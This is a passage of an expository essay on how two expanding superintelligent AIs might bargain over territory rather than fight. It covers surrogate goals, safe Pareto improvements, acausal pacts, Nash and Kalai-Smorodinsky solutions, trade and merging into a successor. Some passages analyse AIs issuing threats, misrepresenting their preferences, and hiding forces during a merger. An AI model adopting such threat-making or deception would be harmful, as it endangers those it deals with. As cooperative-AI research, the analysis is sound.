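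B also needs a way to bind itself to the policy. If the random draw comes up "refuse", B would still rather take the 30 units than fight for 25, and A knows this. B must show A that it will obey the draw and hasn't rigged it, so the policy relies on the same ability to commit that created the danger.

Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, from 2013, can waste less. Under it, a side accepts a bargain it considers unfair only if both sides end up with less than its own idea of fairness would give them. One reader suggested a similar rule, under which each side gets what the other considers fair for it. If A thinks 70–30 is fair and B thinks 60–40 is, A gets 60, B gets 30, and 10 units go to nobody. They could leave those 10 units empty as a buffer zone. B does better than the 28 it would average under the random policy, and A gains nothing by exaggerating its claim, because its share depends only on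 B's view. But a side that has already committed to accepting no less than 70 would refuse this division.

### Deflecting a threat

Carrying out a failed threat doesn't have to destroy anything valuable. An agent with a surrogate goal adds to its goals an aversion to something harmless, and then responds to threats involving that thing exactly as it would to threats against what it originally cared about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann published the idea a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

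Suppose A demands 10 units from B and threatens to ruin some of B's stars if it refuses. Carrying out the threat would use up 5 of A's units, and B would lose 20. If B gives in 70 per cent of the time, A gains 5.5 units on average and B loses 13. Now suppose that, before meeting A, B had given itself an aversion to a certain kind of platinum sphere, as strong as its aversion to losing those stars. A can instead threaten to build such spheres, using 4.9 units of its own resources. B still gives in 70 per cent of the time, but when it refuses, A builds the spheres and the stars survive. A's average gain rises from 5.5 units to 5.53, so it prefers the new threat. B's average loss, measured in staples, falls from 13 units to 7.

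The spheres must take nearly as much of A's resources as ruining the stars would. If they took none, A could make threats that were not worth making before. DiGiovanni accounts for this by requiring the victim to be equally likely to give in to either threat when the original takes very slightly more resources to carry out.

Miller and colleagues describe a cruder use of the same idea, in which a paperclip maximiser gives itself an intense aversion to green paperclips so that enemies who want to hurt it will make them, and so advance its original goal of producing paperclips.

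A must believe that B's aversion is real, or it will threaten the stars as before. Baumann's post argues that B is no worse off in that case, because it still cares about its stars and reacts to threats against them as it always did. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), which applies the idea to agents built on language models, points out that surrogate goals have two advantages over a vow never to give in: they don't harm the side making the threat, and an agent can adopt them without first working out how strong its bargaining position is. However, an agent may have to adopt them before it makes any other commitment. Once it has a surrogate goal, it would dislike having threats against that goal carried out, so it has a reason to bargain moderately. If it sets its demands beforehand, knowing that its successor will bear the threats, it has less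 reason to hold back.

### Keeping the demands but removing the war

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a term Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. Safe Pareto improvements are changes to how agents bargain that leave everyone at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used, and they don't require the agents to agree on what is fair. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of replacing a war over territory with a lottery in which each side has the same odds of winning.

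In the game of Chicken above, A and B could each keep its demand but agree in advance to draw lots if the demands clash. A clash would then bring A an average of 60 units instead of 45, and B 40 instead of 25. But because a clash would no longer lead to war, each side would gain 10 units by binding itself to its demand, whatever the other did. A might have got 70 units from a flexible B, but would now get an average of 60 because the lottery encourages B to bind itself too. And if one side hardened its demands expecting a lottery that the other then refused, the result would be war.

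DiGiovanni therefore considers a condition called participation independence, which requires each side to make the same demands it would have made if the other had refused to take part. To check this, A must know what B's program would have done in a situation that never arose, which is harder than checking what it does.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé use programs that renegotiate. Each program has a default strategy, and when two such programs meet, each works out what would happen if both followed their defaults. If the outcome would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. The paper proves that agents lose nothing by using such a program, as long as they are certain that others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

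The two sides might still insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program propose a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. They show that, under similar assumptions, each side can then secure at least as much as it would get from the efficient outcome that is worst for it. In the game of Chicken, the efficient outcomes are the three peaceful divisions, which all give A at least 50 units and B at least 30. A clash would therefore leave them with at least 50 and 30 instead of 45 and 25, perhaps with 20 units of empty space between them. The paper also shows that the assumptions don't always guarantee more than these minimums.

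This guarantee is weak when the range of possible demands is wide. If A might demand the entire region, the worst efficient outcome for B is to get nothing, which is worse than the 25 units it expects from war. DiGiovanni also reports that the 2024 algorithm needs reworking because it offers its fallback even to opponents that bargain more aggressively. He adds that the proofs assume both sides commit at the same time. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, found that deciding whether a safe improvement exists is computationally hard in some settings, though efficient methods exist in others.

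DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use these arrangements by default but sees a risk that the systems will accidentally rule them out. If A first commits to fighting whenever it gets less than 70 units, with no exception for a lottery or a simulated war, it cannot add one later.

### Pacts with a rival nobody has seen

Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* imagines how A and B could reach an agreement before any signal has passed between them. More than two billion years ago, a newly built superintelligence called 9-tsiak reasons that it is very unlikely to be the first, since the universe is already 12.8 billion years old, and that any older superintelligence would be too strong to defeat. So 9-tsiak simulates the rival it fears most and tries to negotiate its own surrender, threatening to build weapons that would ruin whole regions of space.

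The simulated elder replies that when it woke, it couldn't know that it was the oldest either, and it too began by planning its surrender. Any superintelligence that doesn't know whether it is the oldest would therefore like the strong to spare the weak. If they all reason alike, each can adopt that rule and expect the others to have adopted it too. Some pairs would merge their values, and in others the stronger side would let the weaker keep its own territory. People call such a deal acausal because neither side affects the other before they both agree.

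The story is a thought experiment, and its pact relies heavily on updateless reasoning. By the time A meets B, A may already know that it is stronger. It would then have no reason to spare B unless it followed the policy it would have chosen before it knew. One reader noted that the story also seems to assume diminishing returns. A paperclip maximiser that values every paperclip equally would prefer a 50.001 per cent chance of a whole universe to a guaranteed half. Such a system would want the pact mainly because it avoids the losses of war.

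Each side must also predict the other very accurately. 9-tsiak simulates a generic elder, but the real B came from a history that A knows nothing about, so A can only estimate how such systems usually turn out. B must predict A in turn and let its choice depend on the result. If B would spare A whatever A did, A has no reason to keep its side of the pact. Each prediction must also include the other side's prediction, which creates the same circularity as when two programs simulate each other. Until the fronts are close, neither side has much evidence with which to correct its mistakes. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI's treatment of life on its home planet could later serve as a signal of its goals, and that an AI spread across light-years would find it hard to coordinate a disguise. A could use such clues about B only after their light had reached it.

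Even perfect reasoning might not lead to the same pact. Another reader of the story proposed the opposite rule, which is to kill every younger superintelligence and every civilisation that might build one. A superintelligence that expects the others to follow that rule has little reason to spare anyone.

Simulating a rival in detail is also dangerous, because it exposes the simulator to threats from something that may not exist. The story contains a small example of this commitment race, though it doesn't point out the danger. After 9-tsiak agrees to spare weaker superintelligences, the simulated elder threatens to destroy it unless it also leaves untouched every planet where intelligent life might arise. 9-tsiak objects that beings that don't exist have no leverage, and then gives in.

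Finally, a pact to respect each other's territory doesn't determine where the border lies. A might predict that B expects each side to keep whatever it reached first, while B predicts that A expects an equal division. Both would sincerely intend to keep the pact when they met, but they would still have to decide how much territory each should get.

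## Rules for dividing the territory

In the running example, any division that gives A between 45 and 75 units is better for both A and B than war, which leaves 30 units to argue over. A policy of sometimes refusing unfair offers doesn't settle how to divide those units, because each side needs an idea of the fair share to apply the policy.

### Contact, odds and the Nash solution

The simplest border is the line where the fronts stood at contact. Suppose this line gives each side 50 of the 100 units. Both do better than they would by fighting, but this is partly luck, because the line depends on when each side set out and how fast it travelled, while their war payoffs depend on their current forces. If the line gave A only 40 units, A would do better to fight.

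A and B could instead divide the region by their chances of winning, 60 to 40. If both value territory in proportion to its size, both always do better with this division than with war, because each gets the share it would expect to win by fighting, without the losses. But this rule can leave the weaker side with nothing. Under Lanchester's square law, 120 machines always beat 100 identical ones, so a side with a fifth more machines at the border could claim the entire region.

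The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that takes losses into account as well as odds. The two sides choose the division that maximises

(A's result − A's war payoff) × (B's result − B's war payoff)

If A gets x units, this is (x − 45) × (75 − x), which is largest when x is 60. Each side then gets 15 units more than it would from war. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, list the four conditions, or axioms, from which the rule follows:

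1. No other possible deal is better for both sides.
2. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain the same amount.
3. The units in which each side measures its own success make no difference. A can count paperclips singly or by the dozen, and nobody has to decide how many staples a paperclip is worth.
4. Removing possible deals that the two sides would not have chosen anyway does not change the deal they choose. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

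In the running example, the two sides can divide 30 units of gain in any way. The situation is therefore symmetrical when each side measures its gain relative to what war would bring it, so each must gain 15. When the situation is not symmetrical, Nash rescales both sides' measures so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each side a gain of 1. No possible deal then has gains that add up to more than 2. He places the possible deals within a larger, symmetrical set, in which each side must gain 1. By the fourth condition, this is still the answer when he removes the extra deals.

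The odds of winning and the Nash solution agree in the running example only because war would hurt both sides equally. Suppose A would lose 5 units by fighting and B would lose 25:

| Rule | Each side would lose 15 | A would lose 5, B would lose 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Line of contact | A 50, B 50 | A 50, B 50 (A prefers war, which brings it 55) |
| Chance of winning | A 60, B 40 | A 60, B 40 |
| Nash solution | A 60, B 40 | A 70, B 30 |

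When both sides value territory in proportion to its size, the Nash solution gives A a share equal to its chance of winning a war plus half the difference between B's losses and its own. Every two extra units of damage that A could do to B therefore move the border one unit in A's favour, even if they never fight.

Nash also modelled the bargaining process as a game in which both sides announce a demand at the same moment and fight if the demands are incompatible. Any division in the bargaining range is an equilibrium. If B demands 35 units, for example, A's best demand is 65. Myerson's *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory* (1999) describes how Nash singled out one equilibrium by making both sides slightly unsure how much there is to divide. At 70 to 30, A would lose 25 units if the talks failed and B only 5, so B has less to fear from asking for a little more. The equilibrium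 he singled out is 60 to 40, where each side would lose 15 units.

### Choosing what to threaten

*The Bargaining Problem* assumes that neither party can affect the other without its consent, which is not true of armed neighbours. The calculations above avoid this problem by treating the odds and losses of war as fixed. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, dropped the assumption about consent. In that model, each side first binds itself to a threat that it will carry out if the talks fail, and it chooses the threat for its effect on the final deal. The two then bargain as before, measuring their gains against what would happen if both carried out their threats.

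Suppose A can threaten to burn B's nearest galaxies as well as fight for the disputed region. Carrying out the threat would raise A's losses from 15 units to 25 and B's from 15 to 45, leaving A with 35 units and B with −5. The Nash solution would then give A 70 units instead of 60. A therefore gains 10 units of territory from the threat, although carrying it out would leave A worse off than an ordinary war, which would bring it 45.

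A threat can leave its victim worse off than if the two sides had never negotiated. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a study of cooperation between agents that cannot interact, gives an example in which two players each get a payoff of 3 by looking after themselves. One player can also take an action that leaves it with 2 and the other with −3. If it threatens to do this, the Nash bargaining solution gives it 4.75 and the victim 2.5.

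The same study raises two objections. The model works only if the threatener can bind itself to do something it would rather not do, and a rational opponent should arguably refuse to treat such a threat as the starting point for a deal. *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game* (Houba and Bolt, 1997) analyses a version without commitment, in which the two sides take turns making offers and talks may break down at any time. Its results differ from Nash's and match them only under added assumptions. If A and B can commit, the first objection no longer applies, and whether the threat works depends on whether B has a policy of refusing.

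*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, shows that such a rule gives every player a reason to invent nastier weapons. If a player acquires a way to do harm that its opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, and doesn't care whether it uses it, it can demand $500 for leaving it unused. Diffractor traces the problem to the assumption that having more options never hurts a player. This assumption fails in the game of Chicken, where a driver who was never able to swerve does better than one who could.

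Diffractor suggests measuring gains from a fallback in which each side's plan is its best response to the other's. A's plan to burn galaxies would fail this test, so the border would go back to 60 to 40. But a game may have many such fallbacks, and the method is hard to extend to three or more players. Commenters on Diffractor's post pointed out that an agent could get round the test by changing its preferences before the talks so that it would want to carry out its threat. They also suggested using the actual outcome of failed talks as the fallback, but nobody learns that outcome if talks always succeed. A later proposal, the ROSE value, gives a player nothing for threatening harm that wouldn't benefit it. If an action would gain A 10 units and lose B 100, B gives A about 10 units to prevent it. This would remove most of the reward for threatening to harm the other side, but only if both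 sides adopt the rule.

### Whether bargaining power brings back the arms race

In the 2017 LessWrong debate about war between rational agents, one participant objected that a paperclip maximiser would invest in weapons if it could gain from being dangerous. Its opponent would do the same, and the arms race might turn into the war that the bargain was supposed to prevent. The defender of bargaining answered that neither side has to build weapons, because both can predict how an arms race would go and what it would use up, and account for that in the terms.

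Some numbers show what is at stake. Suppose either side can spend 4 units on weapons that would raise the other's war losses by 20, and that the two will then divide the region by the Nash solution:

| | B does not build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A does not build | A 60, B 40 | A 50, B 46 |
| A builds | A 66, B 30 | A 56, B 36 |

Each superintelligence does better to build weapons, whatever the other does. If both build, the border stays where it was and each is 4 units worse off, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the weapons make war less likely, because fighting would destroy 70 units instead of 30.

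The defender's answer works for weapons that neither side has built when the talks begin. Two technologically mature sides know the same designs, so each can work out what the other could make. But A and B have hundreds of millions of years to arm themselves before they meet. They could avoid wasting resources on weapons if both expected the bargain to count the weapons each could have built, because building them would then gain nothing. But a side that arrived unarmed for this reason would be relying on the restraint of a neighbour that might have armed. Another participant pointed out that a side gaining strength could also drag out the talks.

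### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Under the Nash solution, a side can end up worse off when more deals become possible. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) gives an example in which each of two players gets 0.7. Adding new deals to the old ones raises the first player's result to 0.8 and lowers the second's to 0.65. If A and B used this rule, B might have reason to suppress a discovery that made the region more useful.

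Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different rule from a different set of axioms. They kept the first three conditions and replaced the independence of irrelevant alternatives with a requirement that a side never lose when its opportunities improve. The most a side could hope to gain is what it would get if the other side received only its war payoff. The rule gives both sides the same fraction of that greatest gain, and as large a fraction as possible. As *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) puts it in symbols, the chosen deal keeps the ratio

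(A's gain) / (B's gain) = (A's greatest gain) / (B's greatest gain)

In the running example, the greatest gain is 30 units for each side, so this rule also gives 60 to 40. With losses of 5 and 25 it gives 70 to 30, the same as the Nash solution. The rules can give different divisions when the two sides value territory differently. Suppose war would leave both with nothing, and A values its share x in proportion to its size, while B values its share, 1 − x, at √(1 − x). A quarter of the region is then worth half as much to B as the whole.

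The Nash solution maximizes x × √(1 − x), which gives A two-thirds of the region. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. That maximum is 1 for both, so x = √(1 − x), and A gets about 0.62 of the region. B gets less than half under either rule because it values the first part of its share so highly. If B could pass for a side that values territory in proportion to its size, both rules would give it half, so B has a reason to hide its real preferences.

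The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can depend on deals that the two sides would never choose. Because it takes into account the best outcome each side could hope for, a new deal that is excellent for B and terrible for A can increase B's share. Each side therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much it could gain from its own favourite outcome.

### When the two sides use different rules

Suppose that in the last example A insists on the two-thirds it gets under the Nash solution, and B insists on the 38 per cent it gets under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Their demands add up to about 105 per cent of the region. If neither gives way, they go to war over about a twentieth of the territory and both get nothing. This can happen even though neither has tried to cheat and each can prove that its rule follows from reasonable axioms.

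*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this kind of failure with small learning agents. In one of its games, both players get nothing unless they choose the same option. The first option gives one player 4 points and the other 1, and the second gives each player 2. An agent that maximises the total prefers the first option, one that maximises the worse-off player's result prefers the second, and one that maximises the product of the two results prefers to toss a coin between them.

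In one set of experiments, researchers trained agents separately and then paired them. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually cooperated with partners they had never met. In two games with several reasonable ways to share, they did slightly worse with partners that followed the same idea of fairness and much worse with partners that followed a different one. In the more complicated of these two games, some agents mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

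Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable rules. When an agent noticed that its partner was following a different rule, it chose again from its set before punishing the partner. Coordination then failed only if the two sets had no rule in common. But an agent that accepts two rules will follow whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. Superintelligences would be far better at recognising an honest disagreement, but for them too, accepting more rules would make agreement more likely and exploitation easier.

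### The line of first contact as a focal point

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people often settle on one of several possible outcomes because something draws everyone's attention to it. Myerson explains that such a focal point can be self-fulfilling, because each player does its part when it expects the others to do theirs. Focal points usually come from shared customs and history, which A and B lack, but both can see where their machines met and could use that as the focal point.

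The line of contact makes a good border partly because both sides can find it without revealing their forces or agreeing on who would win a war. Each already has machines on its own side, so neither has to hand over a galaxy and trust the other to honour the rest of the bargain. Both can also easily tell when someone has crossed it. If A demanded a border 10 units further on, B would have to wonder why A would stop there. A demand to keep the existing line doesn't raise that worry.

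Equal shares, or a plane halfway between the two homes, would be just as simple as the line where the fronts met. In the earlier worked example, the fronts met nearer to B's home, so B would prefer the halfway plane. Two mathematically minded systems might also consider the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions. Where machines from both sides have landed in the same galaxy, the line between the fronts may be tangled.

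A custom of keeping whatever one reaches first would also encourage haste. A side could claim a galaxy by landing a single 30-gram replicator in it, then move on without preparing any defence. The other side would have reason to respect such a claim only if it would lose more than it gained by ignoring it. The line of contact can therefore help A and B choose among the divisions that both prefer to war, but it cannot sustain a border outside that range. In the case where A would lose 5 units by fighting and B 25, A's war payoff is 55, so a line that gives A 50 will not hold, however obvious it is. The two sides could still use it as a starting point, with B handing over 5 units or a little more.

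### Trade across the border

So far A and B have wanted the same things, so one side's share could grow only if the other's shrank. If they value things differently, both can gain by trading. Nash illustrated his theory with two people, Bill and Jack, who barter their belongings. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. By the values Nash assigned to these objects, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5.

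Suppose B wants computation instead of staples, and doesn't care when the computation happens. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. The radiation left over from the Big Bang cools as space expands, and in roughly 40 billion years its temperature will be a tenth of what it is now. A unit of energy saved until then could erase ten times as many bits. B therefore wants fuel it can store, while A wants iron.

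Suppose the region's heavy elements are worth 80 units to A and 20 to B, and its hydrogen is worth 20 to A and 80 to B. If they divided both 60 to 40, A would get 60 units and B 40. If A takes all the heavy elements and B takes all the hydrogen, each gets 80. This is also the Nash solution if their war payoffs are still 45 and 25. War would now waste 90 units compared with the best deal, instead of 30, so both have much more reason to avoid it. They might do better still if B fused the hydrogen for energy and gave A the iron that remained. Hydrogen that fuses all the way to iron releases a little under 1 per cent of its mass as energy and leaves the rest as iron.

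The exchange requires a lot of trust. A would have to leave B's hydrogen alone for tens of billions of years, while sitting beside an enormous fuel store that B could use in a war.

Sandberg thinks distant civilisations are unlikely to bargain over raw resources, because shipping the resources would use up the wealth they create. A cargo moving at 80 per cent of light speed carries kinetic energy equivalent to two-thirds of its mass, which is more than even a black hole could extract from it, and the ship must still brake. Sending hydrogen at 1 per cent of light speed takes less than a hundredth of the energy that fusing it would release, but the journey from Andromeda to the Milky Way would last 250 million years. A paperclip maximiser that doesn't care when its paperclips exist might accept the delay.

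Sandberg expects the two sides to trade information or services instead. A message travels at the speed of light and uses very little energy. Two sides with nothing left to invent have no new designs to trade, but each could still offer surveys of distant galaxies, the results of very long computations, or news of a third expansion approaching from the far side of its territory. They could also trade services without moving matter across the border. For example, B could build paperclips in its own galaxies in return for computation in A's.

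Such deals can also reach beyond the border, because either side can send a message directly to a recipient deep inside the other's territory. But when the partners are far apart, one of them has to deliver first. If A sends a survey to B in a galaxy 100 million light-years away, A must wait 200 million years to find out whether B will send what it promised in return, and it cannot take the survey back. They could trade in small instalments, which would make the exchange very slow, or keep copies of the goods at the border, where their machines are close enough to swap them almost at once.

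## Merging into one successor

Two sides that trade across a border have to keep bargaining, checking deliveries and guarding against each other for as long as both exist. Dai proposed a way to do most of this work only once. The two AI systems jointly build a third, which tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, and then hand over to it everything they own and know. If w is the weight on A's goal, the successor maximises

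w × (A's utility) + (1 − w) × (B's utility)

The two sides would have to bargain over w, much as they would over a border.

Dai started with two companies choosing whether to trade or merge. If they trade, they have to negotiate and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates agency costs, the losses that arise when a firm's managers pursue their own interests instead of the owners'. A successor AI that wants exactly what its parents agreed on would have no such interests. The parents would need to check it only while building it, which Dai thought much easier than checking what code an existing AI runs (the fake-copy problem). Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

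Minds that cannot merge could rewrite their own goals to match, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. Dai noted that this might stop working once only two groups were left, because there would be no outsider to trust. A and B are the only two groups from the start.

### What a merger adds to a border

*The Hour I First Believed* calls this kind of deal a "values handshake" and gives two advantages over splitting the universe. The successor can put each resource to its best use without any trade, and it presents a united front to a third party. In the earlier example, heavy elements were worth 80 units to A and 20 to B, and hydrogen was worth 20 to A and 80 to B. For any w between 0.2 and 0.8, a successor would use all the heavy elements for A's goal and all the hydrogen for B's. Each side would get 80 units, as it would from trading, but A would not have a rival's fuel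 store next to it.

A complete merger would also end the need to guard the border. Neither side could grow stronger than the other, so neither would have a reason to start a preventive war.

How much the two sides gain from using resources better depends on how far their goals conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives the example of animal welfarists who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals and deep ecologists who object to interference with nature. If the welfarists choose the methods that the ecologists mind least, each side gets 60 for certain, instead of an average of 50 from a winner-takes-all contest. Such gains usually exist unless the two sets of values are exact opposites.

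Paperclips and staples compete for the same steel, so this kind of gain disappears. Alexander's essay imagines a successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix, but a weighted average of the two goals would not normally produce a mix. If w is 0.6, each unit of steel is worth 0.6 to the successor as paperclips and 0.4 as staples, so it makes only paperclips. If w is 0.5, it has no preference between them. The parents could then add a rule to break ties in favour of a 60–40 mix, but if staples turned out to be even 1 per cent easier to make, there would be no tie and the successor would make only staples. A and B would do better to fix the quantities directly or draw lots.

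### When half the universe is worth nothing

Less than two months after making the proposal, Dai gave two examples in which it fails (*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, 2008). In the first, one AI scores 1 if at least 60 per cent of the reachable universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other scores the same way for staples. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they ruin each other in a war or take half the universe each.

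Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI build a successor that gives equal weight to both goals. It would have a 95 per cent chance of reaching the paperclip target if it pursued only paperclips, or a 94 per cent chance of reaching the staple target if it pursued only staples. Its expected score is 0.475 for paperclips and 0.47 for staples, so it pursues only paperclips. The staple AI can predict this and refuses to merge. Giving staples enough extra weight to change the successor's choice makes it pursue only staples, so the paperclip AI refuses instead.

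The difficulty is that an agent that maximises expected utility always finds at least one of two outcomes at least as good as a coin toss between them. The two parents, however, would both accept a coin toss even though neither outcome, if certain, would be acceptable to both.

They can solve this by drawing lots for the weights. Both hand over their resources, a random draw sets w to 1 or 0, and the successor pursues a single goal. With an even draw, the paperclip AI has a 47.5 per cent chance of success and the staple AI has a 47 per cent chance. A similar example appears in the comments on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum essay about combining many people's preferences in one AI. In that example, each side needs 90 per cent of the universe and has a 30 per cent chance of getting it by fighting. If the winner of the draw is sure to reach its target,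 both sides gain from any lottery that gives each more than a 30 per cent chance.

The handover has to come before the draw, because a side that lost the draw while it still had its forces might go to war. The draw must also be one that neither side can control. In one method, each side secretly chooses a digit from 0 to 9 and sends it to the other in an encrypted form that it cannot change later, so that neither can choose after seeing the other's digit. The two digits are then revealed and added. If the last digit of the total is between 0 and 5, paperclips win, which gives them a 60 per cent chance. As long as one side chooses at random, every last digit is equally likely, whatever the other side does.

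One participant in that discussion accepted that the lottery works but found it unsatisfying, because the parents have to choose the compromise themselves and the successor ends up with only one parent's goal. These objections matter for finding a general way to combine preferences, but A and B need only an arrangement that both prefer to war.

### Why the successor would use a weighted sum

The case for a weighted sum rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, originally as an argument about ethics. The theorem assumes that the parents and the successor all rank gambles by expected utility and agree on the probabilities. It also assumes that if both parents consider one gamble at least as good as another, the successor does too, and that if at least one of them also strictly prefers it, so does the successor. It follows that the successor must rank gambles by a weighted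 sum of the parents' utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof by dividing fruit between two people. The same reasoning works for galaxies. Suppose A and B could each receive a galaxy, and compare two gambles:

1. There is an even chance that both receive their galaxies or that neither does.
2. There is an even chance that only A receives its galaxy or that only B does.

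A has a 50 per cent chance of a galaxy in either gamble, and so does B. Neither parent cares which gamble it faces, so the successor must value the two gambles equally. If V is the successor's utility for each outcome, then

V(both) + V(neither) = V(only A) + V(only B)

Setting V(neither) to zero makes the value of satisfying both parents equal to the sum of the values of satisfying each one alone. The weights reflect how much the successor values satisfying each parent alone, and the theorem does not determine what they should be.

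A successor that doesn't maximize a weighted sum of its parents' utilities, for instance because it values equality for its own sake, can choose something that both parents think is worse than another available option. But Harsanyi's theorem does not guarantee that each parent does better by merging than by staying separate. In the 60 per cent example, the successor with fixed weights meets all of Harsanyi's conditions, and one parent still refuses to build it.

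### Two guesses at the same lock

In Dai's second example, the parents no longer agree on probabilities. Two AIs find an alien object that looks like a safe with a combination lock. The next day, they can try combinations for $1 each. Each AI values the contents at 3 units and the best alternative use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure that it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ because they started with different beliefs.

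If the parents stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units. If they merge and the successor averages their beliefs, the successor gives each guess a 45 per cent chance of being right. It then expects only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 units from trying a guess, less than the 2 it could get by spending the dollar elsewhere, so it tries neither. Both parents can foresee this and refuse to merge.

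Fearon adopted Harsanyi's view of disagreement between rational agents, which implies that the AIs should compare evidence until they agree. If they still disagree, no way of averaging their beliefs works in general. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) recounts Philippe Mongin's 1995 result that when people differ in both beliefs and tastes, a group can maximise expected utility and always respect unanimous preferences only if one member dictates.

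### Letting the better predictor gain influence

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the computer scientist Andrew Critch studied which policies are Pareto optimal for two parent agents that build a third to act for them. He avoided averaging the parents' beliefs. He allowed the new agent to choose at random between complete policies at the start and then keep to its choice, which is a formal version of the lottery above.

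*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a later version of the work, states the result as two rules. The successor must use each parent's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that parent. It must also multiply each parent's original weight by the probability that the parent's beliefs gave to everything the successor has since observed. The parent that predicts better therefore gains influence. If both parents have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and the rules reduce to Harsanyi's formula.

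In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. The robot starts by giving their preferences equal weight. If the cake is red, the weights become 90 per cent for Alice and 10 per cent for Bob, and the reverse if it is green. The robot gives the whole cake to anyone whose weight is above two-thirds, so Alice gets all of a red cake and Bob gets all of a green one.

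| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | Each would get on average if both colours were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to whoever predicted the colour | 27 | 27 | 15 |

Critch and Russell prove that no fixed weights can give both people an expected 27. One might still be wary of the policy, for the reason shown in the last column. Alice and Bob both like it only because each expects to win the bet, and an outsider who thought the colours equally likely would advise them to share the cake.

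Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) connects it to another impossibility result. Suppose a group must follow its members when they all agree, and may rank one option at least as high as another only if at least one member does. The group can then respect everyone's preferences only if all members start from the same single set of probabilities.

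If the parents start with equal weights, Critch's rule lets the successor try both guesses on the safe and use the contents for the parent whose guess works. Each parent again expects 2.7 units, so both can accept the merger. But the change in weights also affects everything the successor does afterwards. If A's guess opens the safe, A's weight becomes at least nine times B's. If the successor then had to choose between making paperclips and staples, and steel was equally useful for both, it would make only paperclips until later observations favoured B.

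Over billions of years, even small differences in prediction could leave one parent with almost no influence. If A repeatedly gives a probability of 0.8 to what happens and B gives 0.4, the ratio of A's weight to B's doubles with each observation, growing about a thousandfold after ten. Both parents accept this in advance because each expects to be the better predictor. Critch and Russell warn that such a contract works only if the parties still honour it after its implicit bets have been settled. A full merger could help, because the losing parent would no longer have its own forces to break the agreement.

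The result also requires each parent to know what the other believes and not want to change its own beliefs in response. Getting honest reports of those beliefs may be hard. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* describes a 2020 proof by Bahel and Sprumont that if a rule respects unanimity and gives nobody a reason to misreport beliefs or tastes, then a single party decides in each state of the world.

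### Handing over across light-years

A and B could build their successor at the border, with machines from both sides watching every step. But the side that transferred its forces to the successor first might find that the other had kept its own. One solution is to build the successor to act exactly as the first side would until the other has also transferred its forces, and only then to pursue the compromise. Neither side then loses anything by going first, as long as the successor can tell whether the other's transfer is complete.

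A cannot easily tell whether B has handed over everything. Watching the successor being built shows both parents what it will do, but it doesn't show A what B has kept elsewhere. If B hands over a hundred galaxies and hides a small fleet in another, it benefits from the merger and can still attack. Transferring territory in small, matching steps would limit what each side risks at a time, but it would not reveal a reserve that B never meant to transfer.

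Joint construction may also have less advantage over inspection than Dai first suggested. An AI could prove what code it runs by rebuilding itself from scratch while the other side watched, using the same technology a merger requires. Participants in a later online discussion concluded that two AIs can enforce the same agreements by reading each other's programs as by merging, provided they can make random draws together. A merger therefore leaves A and B with as much to bargain over as before.

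The two superintelligences cannot merge everywhere at once because their territories are too large. In the worked example, when the two first meet, the front on the far side of A's territory is 1,200 million light-years from the meeting point and still moving away at 80 per cent of light speed. A message from the border would take 6 billion years to catch it, even ignoring the expansion of space. The merger would spread outwards from the border, and machines it had not yet reached would keep pursuing their original goals.

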